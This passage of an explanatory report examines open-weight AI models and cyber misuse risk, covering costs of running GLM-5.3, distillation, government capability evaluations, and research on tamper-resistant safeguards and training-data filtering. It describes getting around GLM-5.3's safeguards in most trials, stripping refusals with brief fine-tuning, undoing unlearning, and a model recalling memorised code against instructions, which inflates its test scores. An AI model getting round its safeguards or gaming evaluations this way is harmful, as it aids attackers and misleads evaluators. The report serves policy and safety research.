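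*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI applied GLM-5.2's post-training recipe to more tasks of more kinds. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, in a simulated workspace, and an automatic check scores the result. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This way, the model can practise skills that nobody has demonstrated to it.

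GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company could have tried the same thing. It would still have needed thousands of well-designed tasks, reliable ways to score them, engineers who could keep the training stable, and many chips. A common way of training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 12 terabytes for a model of this size. That is the memory of about 150 H100s, not counting the machines that run the simulated workspaces. Cheaper methods train a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged. A hobbyist can rent the chips for these methods, which are often enough to change a model's manner or remove its refusals, but they are less promising for large gains in ability.

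People outside the leading companies have rebuilt other advances without any weights to start from. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies also built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. Knowing that something can be done makes it much easier to reproduce. But all of this was done by research teams with substantial computing hardware, so it doesn't show that a lone attacker could do the same.

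### Copying from a stronger model

Developers who can use a stronger model but can't download it can still distil it, which means training their own model on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The evidence is Anthropic's own account data, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

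Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens. That much data could therefore have helped MiniMax considerably with post-training, though DeepSeek gathered far less.

Distillation transfers some skills much better than others. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The smallest scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored only 33.8%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably lets a developer approach a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, and that the saving can be much larger for one narrow skill. The larger saving matters for misuse because a criminal who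 wants help with hacking doesn't need a model with broad abilities.

A developer who imitates another model through distillation usually has to add reinforcement learning, which requires suitable tasks and hardware, to get a model that reasons well in unfamiliar situations. In the reply Anthropic published in July, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States but not level with it. Epoch AI similarly doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

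### Running a full-size model

Someone who only wants to use a published model can skip the work of building one. They need chips fast enough to run it and enough memory to hold its weights.

Reports of GLM-5.3's size differ. Z.AI's page for the model family, *GLM-5* (2026), lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 uses the same base. Hugging Face automatically counts 753 billion parameters in the published files. Spheron, which rents out chips, mentions both figures and treats the hardware requirements as essentially the same as GLM-5.2's.

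The model is a "mixture of experts" that sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, so only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters are active at any moment. This makes it faster, but all the parts have to stay in memory because the next token may go through any of them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. Z.AI also publishes a version at roughly one byte per parameter, and volunteers have made versions at about half a byte, which lose some quality.

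An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-byte version needs two servers with eight H100s each. Renting both servers at $24 an hour each costs about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Buying the 16 chips at $40,000 each would cost $640,000, not including the servers or electricity. The half-byte version fits on one server. Kimi K3 needs nearly four times as much memory as GLM-5.3.

At these prices, most hobbyists can't afford to keep a private copy permanently, but they can afford to run one for an afternoon. Several users can also share the cost, since a server can work on many requests at once. These costs keep falling, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance had dropped five- to tenfold a year.

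### Running a small model at home

GLM-5.3-Flash is the smaller version that alarmed jyn in September. It has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 160 gigabytes, which fits in a well-equipped desktop computer.

jyn cites a test in which an Nvidia card costing about $6,000 produced around 20 tokens a second, and expected about 30 from an Apple desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory, at a starting price of about $9,500. More efficient software might raise that to 45. People clearly wanted a model they could run themselves. By 2 September, according to the Italian technology company noze, they had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 times for the full-size model.

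At 20 tokens a second, a home computer produces about 1.7 million tokens a day. Z.AI charges $4.40 per million output tokens for the full-size model, which is better, so the same amount of text would cost less than $8 there. It would take years to recover the price of the hardware. The main reason to run such a model at home is privacy, which also appeals to an attacker who doesn't want anyone reading the requests.

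Running a model at home is also slow. In one of Z.AI's hacking tests, GLM-5.3 had up to six hours per task at 115 tokens a second. A home computer running at 20 tokens a second would need about 35 hours to produce as much text as GLM-5.3 could in six. That delay would matter little to a patient attacker with one target, but it would seriously hinder someone trying to attack thousands of systems before their owners install a patch.

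### What else an attacker needs

Getting the model to run takes little skill. Z.AI's model card lists several programs that can run GLM-5.3, and companies such as Spheron publish the commands to type. Other people have already made versions of Flash that no longer refuse harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't have to remove the refusals.

An attacker also needs software that turns the model into an agent by letting it run commands, read the results and try again. Z.AI ran most of its hacking tests inside Claude Code, a tool Anthropic makes for programmers, so suitable software is easy to find. But an attacker also has to arrange what the testers provided: direct access to the target software, up to 300 rounds of interaction in one case, and a reliable way to check whether the attack had worked.

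In a real attack, somebody has to choose a worthwhile target, find out what software it runs, reach it without being noticed and recognise when the model is wrong. A thief then has to sell the stolen data or collect a ransom without getting caught. jyn expects human involvement to become negligible, but concedes that a lot may still be needed to get from an instruction like "break this" to a working exploit. jyn also notes that removing a model's refusals may make it worse at harmful tasks it was not trained on.

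An experienced criminal already has most of these skills, and the model helps them work faster. A beginner can learn from the model but may not be able to tell whether its advice is good. In biology, an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory practice, which the weights don't provide.

### Who can do what

The budgets in this table are rough illustrations, and the columns assume that the weights of models such as GLM-5.3 stay public.

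| Actor | Train a model from scratch | Improve published weights | Run published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with $10,000 | One like GPT-2 | Small changes on rented chips | Flash at home, or a full-size model for some hours |
| Criminal group with $1 million | One far behind the frontier | Specialised training, if it can recruit the staff | A full-size model, privately and continuously |
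| AI company with hundreds of millions | One close to the frontier | Large gains, as with GLM-5.3 | Many copies at once |
| State | A frontier model, if it has the chips and staff | As a company | Many copies at once |

What an individual can build or run depends almost entirely on what other people publish. Someone with $10,000 can't train anything close to GLM-5.3 but can run its smaller version for as long as the hardware lasts. If Z.AI had kept both models private, that person would have had to use an older model or pay for a service that could monitor their use.

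A criminal group has more options. It can rent servers under a false name, buy resold accounts for closed models, and perhaps distil one useful skill from those models. If *k* is 10, it could train today's $100 million model about two years from now, but by then it would probably have downloaded something better. It may have more trouble finding engineers willing to work for it than finding money.

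Withholding an improved model while its base model stays public hinders a criminal group more than a rival company. Both have the same files, but the company might be able to match Z.AI's post-training.

The ability to build a capable model varies more among states than among other kinds of actors. The United States and China have companies that can build capable models without anyone else's weights, although US export rules limit China's supply of chips. A poorer government depends on published weights much as an individual does, unless its intelligence service can steal unpublished ones.

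## How soon open models match restricted ones

Most attackers can't build a capable model, so they have to wait until somebody publishes one. How long they wait depends on the catch-up time, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. Most estimates for 2026 range from three to seven months.

### How testers measure the gap

Testers give open and closed models the same tasks, look for the first closed model that scored as well as the open one, and compare release dates:

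*catch-up time = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with an equal score*

*How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which passed a score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview first did.

One test is a poor basis for such a comparison, because a lucky score can shift the answer by months. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers combined many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is. On their scale:

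*odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)*

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one, when its ability is 400 points higher.

Test scores can make the gap look shorter or longer than it is, because developers can train a model towards a well-known test, or the test's answers can end up in the training data by accident. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found the model significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 was 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on a public programming test and 19 points behind on PortBench.

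Old tests also hide the gap, because every good model now passes them. On a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, which would suggest no gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years.

Testers can also fail to get the best out of a model, a problem known as weak elicitation. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured the longest hacking tasks models could handle, by how long the same tasks take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. Lyptus found that the manageable length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the extra tokens made as much difference as ten months of progress:

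*5.7 × log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 10 months*

A tester who gave one model a larger budget than another could therefore erase the gap or double it. Lyptus estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, which by its measure meant they could handle tasks about half as long.

Luck tends to lengthen the measured gap between closed and open models. The first model to pass a given score has often done unusually well by chance. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so *How far behind are open models?* points out that closed models get more chances to pass a score early.

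A model can match its rivals at one skill and be well behind at another. Axios reports that, in Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both on ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit flaws. An attacker needs both skills, so the larger gap matters more unless a person or another model can supply the missing skill.

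### Two governments test GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most detailed measurement of the gap between open and restricted models in hacking. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models most likely to lead the field, in two ways.

One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 needed roughly one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all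 four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The other was a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

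AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. The two ranges overlap, and each rests on a few models, so the shorter gap is modest evidence that open models are catching up faster. AISI gives less weight to the simulated network attack than to the narrow tasks because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled in the attack because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

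The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Someone could therefore make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its own costs may have differed.

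The study has other limits. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results apply only to hacking. AISI declined to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had just made some of the largest advances it had seen.

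CAISI's assessment, finished the same month, reached a similar figure with mostly different tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It tested the newest closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the results fairly compare the models' abilities, but not the abilities an attacker could use.

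### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The clearest real test of withholding a dangerous model began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to chosen defenders, through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic considered it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help, and expected other developers' models to gain the same ability.

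Open models seemed likely to need longer than usual to match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found it around seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks. If closed models had only returned to the trend and open models had stayed four to seven months behind them, an open model would have reached Mythos Preview's level 11 to 14 months later, in the spring of 2027.

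Another closed model matched Mythos within weeks. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest narrow tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the advance was therefore not limited to one company's models. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, though with safeguards against misuse.

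Z.AI announced the open model GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights on August 28. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Anthropic published its own on 29 September in the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The figures below come from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), which compares the two sets of tests.

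| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with credit for partial exploits | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |

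Anthropic's results show almost no difference between the two models. If two equally good models each made 410 attempts, they would differ by chance by six or more successes over half the time. The difference on the other test was only two tasks, which is equally weak evidence that one model is better. But GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on that test, so GLM-5.3 could do something that the best closed models of February could not.

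CAISI's results look much worse for GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's. Vonk explains that Anthropic counted complete exploits among all attempts, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, whereas CAISI compared it with the best American model available in September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Four months before 28 August is late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the newest models.

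Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, which Barry gives as six to seven months, also fits if it is counted back from the date it was published. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as the distance between "today's best open-weight model" and earlier closed ones. Six to seven months before that issue is late March to late April, which again includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. A gap counted back from today grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, while a gap between release dates stays fixed. Confusing the two can make the same model look several months better or worse.

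Outside the benchmarks, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. These are single cases in which skilled people chose the target, so they show what the models can do but not how often they would succeed.

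The published model, GLM-5.3, was also easier to misuse than Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated trials, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.AI and profits from the conclusion that closed models are safer. CAISI doesn't sell AI models, and its tests support the main claim about GLM-5.3's abilities, though not the claim about its safeguards.

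### What the delay was worth

Attackers had to wait 143 days (4.7 months) after the announcement of Mythos Preview before they could download a model about as good at building exploits. Z.AI's own delay accounts for 14 of those days.

| Event | Date | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
| Z.AI publishes GLM-5.2, still well behind | 16 June | 70 |
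| Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 |
| Z.AI publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 28 August | 143 |

The 143 days measure the benefit of keeping Mythos Preview's weights private, not what Project Glasswing's stricter limits on access added. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its leading models, so the realistic alternative to those limits was to sell Mythos Preview to everyone behind safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. How much the limits reduced misuse depends on how many people would have got past those safeguards. The limits may also have made Mythos Preview harder to distil.

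Glasswing gave defenders time to look for flaws before GLM-5.3 was available. Fasano and colleagues say defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. VulnCheck's count shows that fixing flaws was much harder for maintainers than finding them with Mythos Preview. Attackers can use GLM-5.3 to look for the flaws that remain. The model can also help reduce the risk it created. Axios reports that Z.AI says its GLM models have found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and that it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

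Later tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but not the best closed models at carrying out whole attacks. In October the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, which required it to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something failed. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the most Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets were not identical.

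*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that Irregular saw closed models start to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that account, an open model took more than eight months to show the first signs of the same ability. Judging GLM-5.3 by exploits alone would have made the gap seem about half as long.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the model's scores. When it hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model reconstructed the original code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing the original with the altered code could reveal the flaw. The model sometimes reconstructed the code after it had already found the flaw, so its success did not always depend on memory. In other tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular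 told it not to. Closed models have memorised public code too, so this distorts their scores as well and does not necessarily make open models look better by comparison. But memorised code would help an attacker much less with a company's private software.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment avoids part of this problem because the patches were new. In Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), GLM-5.3 built exploits that needed only one click from the victim. The model worked from the patches, so its task was easier than finding an unknown flaw in a finished program.

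### When weights leak

A restriction on a model can also end before anyone builds an equal one, if its weights leak. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody on the internet forum 4chan posted a link to a copy, and people began to share the files through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then there were too many to remove them all.

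Within ten days of the leak, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and a group at Stanford University had fine-tuned the same model into a basic assistant for less than $600. In July, Meta published LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download.

Meta's restriction had delayed access by a week for anyone who could find the leaked copy. The delay for Mythos Preview lasted 143 days, until Z.AI matched the model, with no known leak of its weights before then. Meta had sent its model files to chosen outsiders, so one careless or rebellious recipient was enough to end the restriction. Anthropic let its chosen partners use Mythos Preview without giving them a copy, so the few unauthorised people who reportedly got in on the first day had no copy to share once Anthropic shut them out.

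Keeping the weights on a company's own servers doesn't protect them from a skilled thief. A state that stole them would probably keep them secret, so the theft might shorten the delay only for that state.

### Where the gap stands in late 2026

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released shortly before GLM-5.3, shows how hard it is to reduce the gap to one number. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. Yet it produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench.

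Kimi K3 was far behind on average, but an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed. By that standard, Kimi K3 could complete the attack, as four closed models already could. UK AISI and CAISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once someone had given it access. On a better-defended network, failed attempts might alert the defenders before one succeeded.

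The gap in general ability has been shorter and steadier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla.

The newest estimate is lower still. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so the short gap depends on one or two developers. Raschka compares language models generally, but GLM-5.3's results show that a model's general standing is a poor guide to how well it can carry out a long attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro might therefore be more than three months behind at hacking, or less if Moonshot AI trained it specifically for security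 work.

All these figures measure how long open models took to match older closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time open models will take to match today's best closed model. Nobody can measure that gap yet. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's general index. If the gap of three to seven months holds, people will be able to download a model of that quality between February and June 2027. It could take longer if Fable 5.2 relies on methods that other developers can't easily copy, or if the Chinese companies that now lead in open weights decide to keep their best models closed.

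## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

GLM-5.3 came with safeguards, but Anthropic's testers got around them in most trials. If developers could build lasting safeguards into the weights, they could publish a capable model without its most dangerous skills, and much of the dispute over open weights would disappear. Researchers have tried training models to resist tampering, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and confining dangerous skills to a part of the model that the developer removes before release.

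### Why trained refusals come off

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training. Developers then teach them to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests paired with refusals. This changes how a model responds to these requests but leaves most of the relevant knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing without teaching it anything about hacking or pathogens.

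Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Disabling them usually takes at most a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call the computing required negligible. Fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

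Unlearning techniques try to erase knowledge from a finished model, but most seem only to hide it. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers expect attackers to retrain their model, so they try to make it resistant beforehand. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two such methods. The first, TAR, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning in each round of training and measures how strongly the altered model prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective.

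The second method, SEAM, tries to make the attack backfire. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors on the examples it is given. Let *h* be the direction that improves harmful answers and *b* the direction that improves ordinary ones. SEAM measures how closely they agree:

*similarity = (h · b) ÷ (|h| × |b|)*

The result is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. SEAM pushes it towards −1, so that anyone who trains the model to give better harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

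Kuo and colleagues tested attacks that need few resources and no retraining. These attacks raised the share of harmful requests that protected models answered from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than SEAM in most of these tests. Both methods guard against retraining but leave the harmful knowledge in the weights, so an attacker may be able to reach it without retraining the model.

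Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity while harmless text produces the usual activity. In O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), circuit breaking suppressed knowledge well as long as nobody changed the weights, but fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid the suppression. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might remove the protection without noticing.

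Developers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attacked them. One likely reason for the difference is that developers train each defence against a narrow set of attacks, while a real attacker can choose any method. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

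### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Leaving dangerous information out of a model's training data could prevent the model from learning it and later providing it to users. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this approach by training language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats.

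The researchers filtered the text in two stages. A keyword search cleared every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspect words, which was about 92% of the pre-training documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, classified the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents and included a lot of harmless biology.

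Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of weapons without being especially dangerous. On the original test, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. In other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

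The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training.

Maiwald and colleagues are less impressed by the same experiment because they calculate that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single advanced chip and costs around $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps take little computing, but expect attackers to have more trouble finding suitable text. The text collection and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection containing dangerous information would require rarer expertise. Anyone able to assemble it would presumably already know much of what the model lacked.

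They also tried to mislead the models by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false information about biology helped them guess answers.

### Biology models and missing viruses

Suitable data is much easier to find for specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. The best-known of these models is Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of exclusion as the default safeguard for such models.

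*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could teach Evo 2 about viruses that its developers had left out of its training data. One test compared the model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins with laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no agreement in ranking and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The fine-tuning took 28.9 H100 GPU-hours, or about $90 at $3 an hour.

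Excluding a single species did little, because the model could learn about it from close relatives, but excluding a whole genus of related species worked much better. Even before any fine-tuning, some of the relevant information was present in Evo 2's internal activity, so the filter had not removed everything. Wei and colleagues stress that the scores were still low and that their findings do not show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

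Tests on Evo 2 can't show how much filtering its training data achieved, because nobody has trained an identical model without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained matched pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely affected their performance on others. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

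Restoring the lost performance was cheap at every size. It cost at most $47 to $79 for the largest model and took less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. The cost rose with size, though, and Maiwald and colleagues think it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest models, it rose very roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost around $5,000 to $8,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a criminal group with a million dollars.

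Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering needs support from controls on access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results give some reason to think data controls could work, since the models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, so new controls would mainly protect data that scientists have not yet published.

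### Keeping risky skills in a removable part

A developer who filters virology out of the training data also loses a model that could help vaccine researchers. To serve both the public and approved virologists, the company would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run. The company AE Studio collaborated with Anthropic on the work. In the reply Anthropic published in July, Amodei mentioned it as a promising way to make open weights safer.

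The method, called GRAM, adds small modules to the layers of an ordinary language model, one for each risky field. In simple form:

*layer output = shared part + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …*

Each *m* is 1 if the module is present and 0 if the developer has removed it. During training, the label on each piece of text determines which parts of the model it updates. Virology text passes through the shared part and the virology module. In the main experiment, it always updated the module but updated the shared part only half the time. Ordinary text always updates the shared part. For a fifth of that text, the experiment also switched on a random module so that the shared part would learn to work with or without one. The developer could then delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the full model on its own servers for approved users.

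To measure how much of a skill remains, Roland and colleagues compare the model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

*compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ its full training*

In a first test on simple children's stories, GRAM averaged a ratio of 0.95 (1 means that nothing is missing) on topics the researchers kept. One topic they removed scored 0.61, meaning the model still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model would after 61% of its training. Removing a module therefore weakens a skill without eliminating it, because general knowledge of language carries over.

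The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM removed the targeted skills and kept the others about as well as filtering did. It used a fifth of the training compute, because filtering required training five separate models. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed skills more thoroughly as the models grew.

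GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training text. Its ratio on removed skills was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). With filtering, unlabelled virology text trains the whole model, but with GRAM, much of what the model learns from that text still seems to end up in the virology module. This may be the method's most useful property, because no developer can correctly label everything on the web.

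There is much less evidence that GRAM resists tampering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore each missing skill with about half a million training tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect a larger effort to restore part of the skill, as it would in a filtered model. They also don't know whether the separation survives post-training, which every useful assistant goes through, or whether it works in models the size of GLM-5.3.

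### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in a small, recognisable set of documents, as is the case for much of virology. A model that has never read about a laboratory technique is unlikely to work it out from unrelated text, and most users will never notice that the information is missing.

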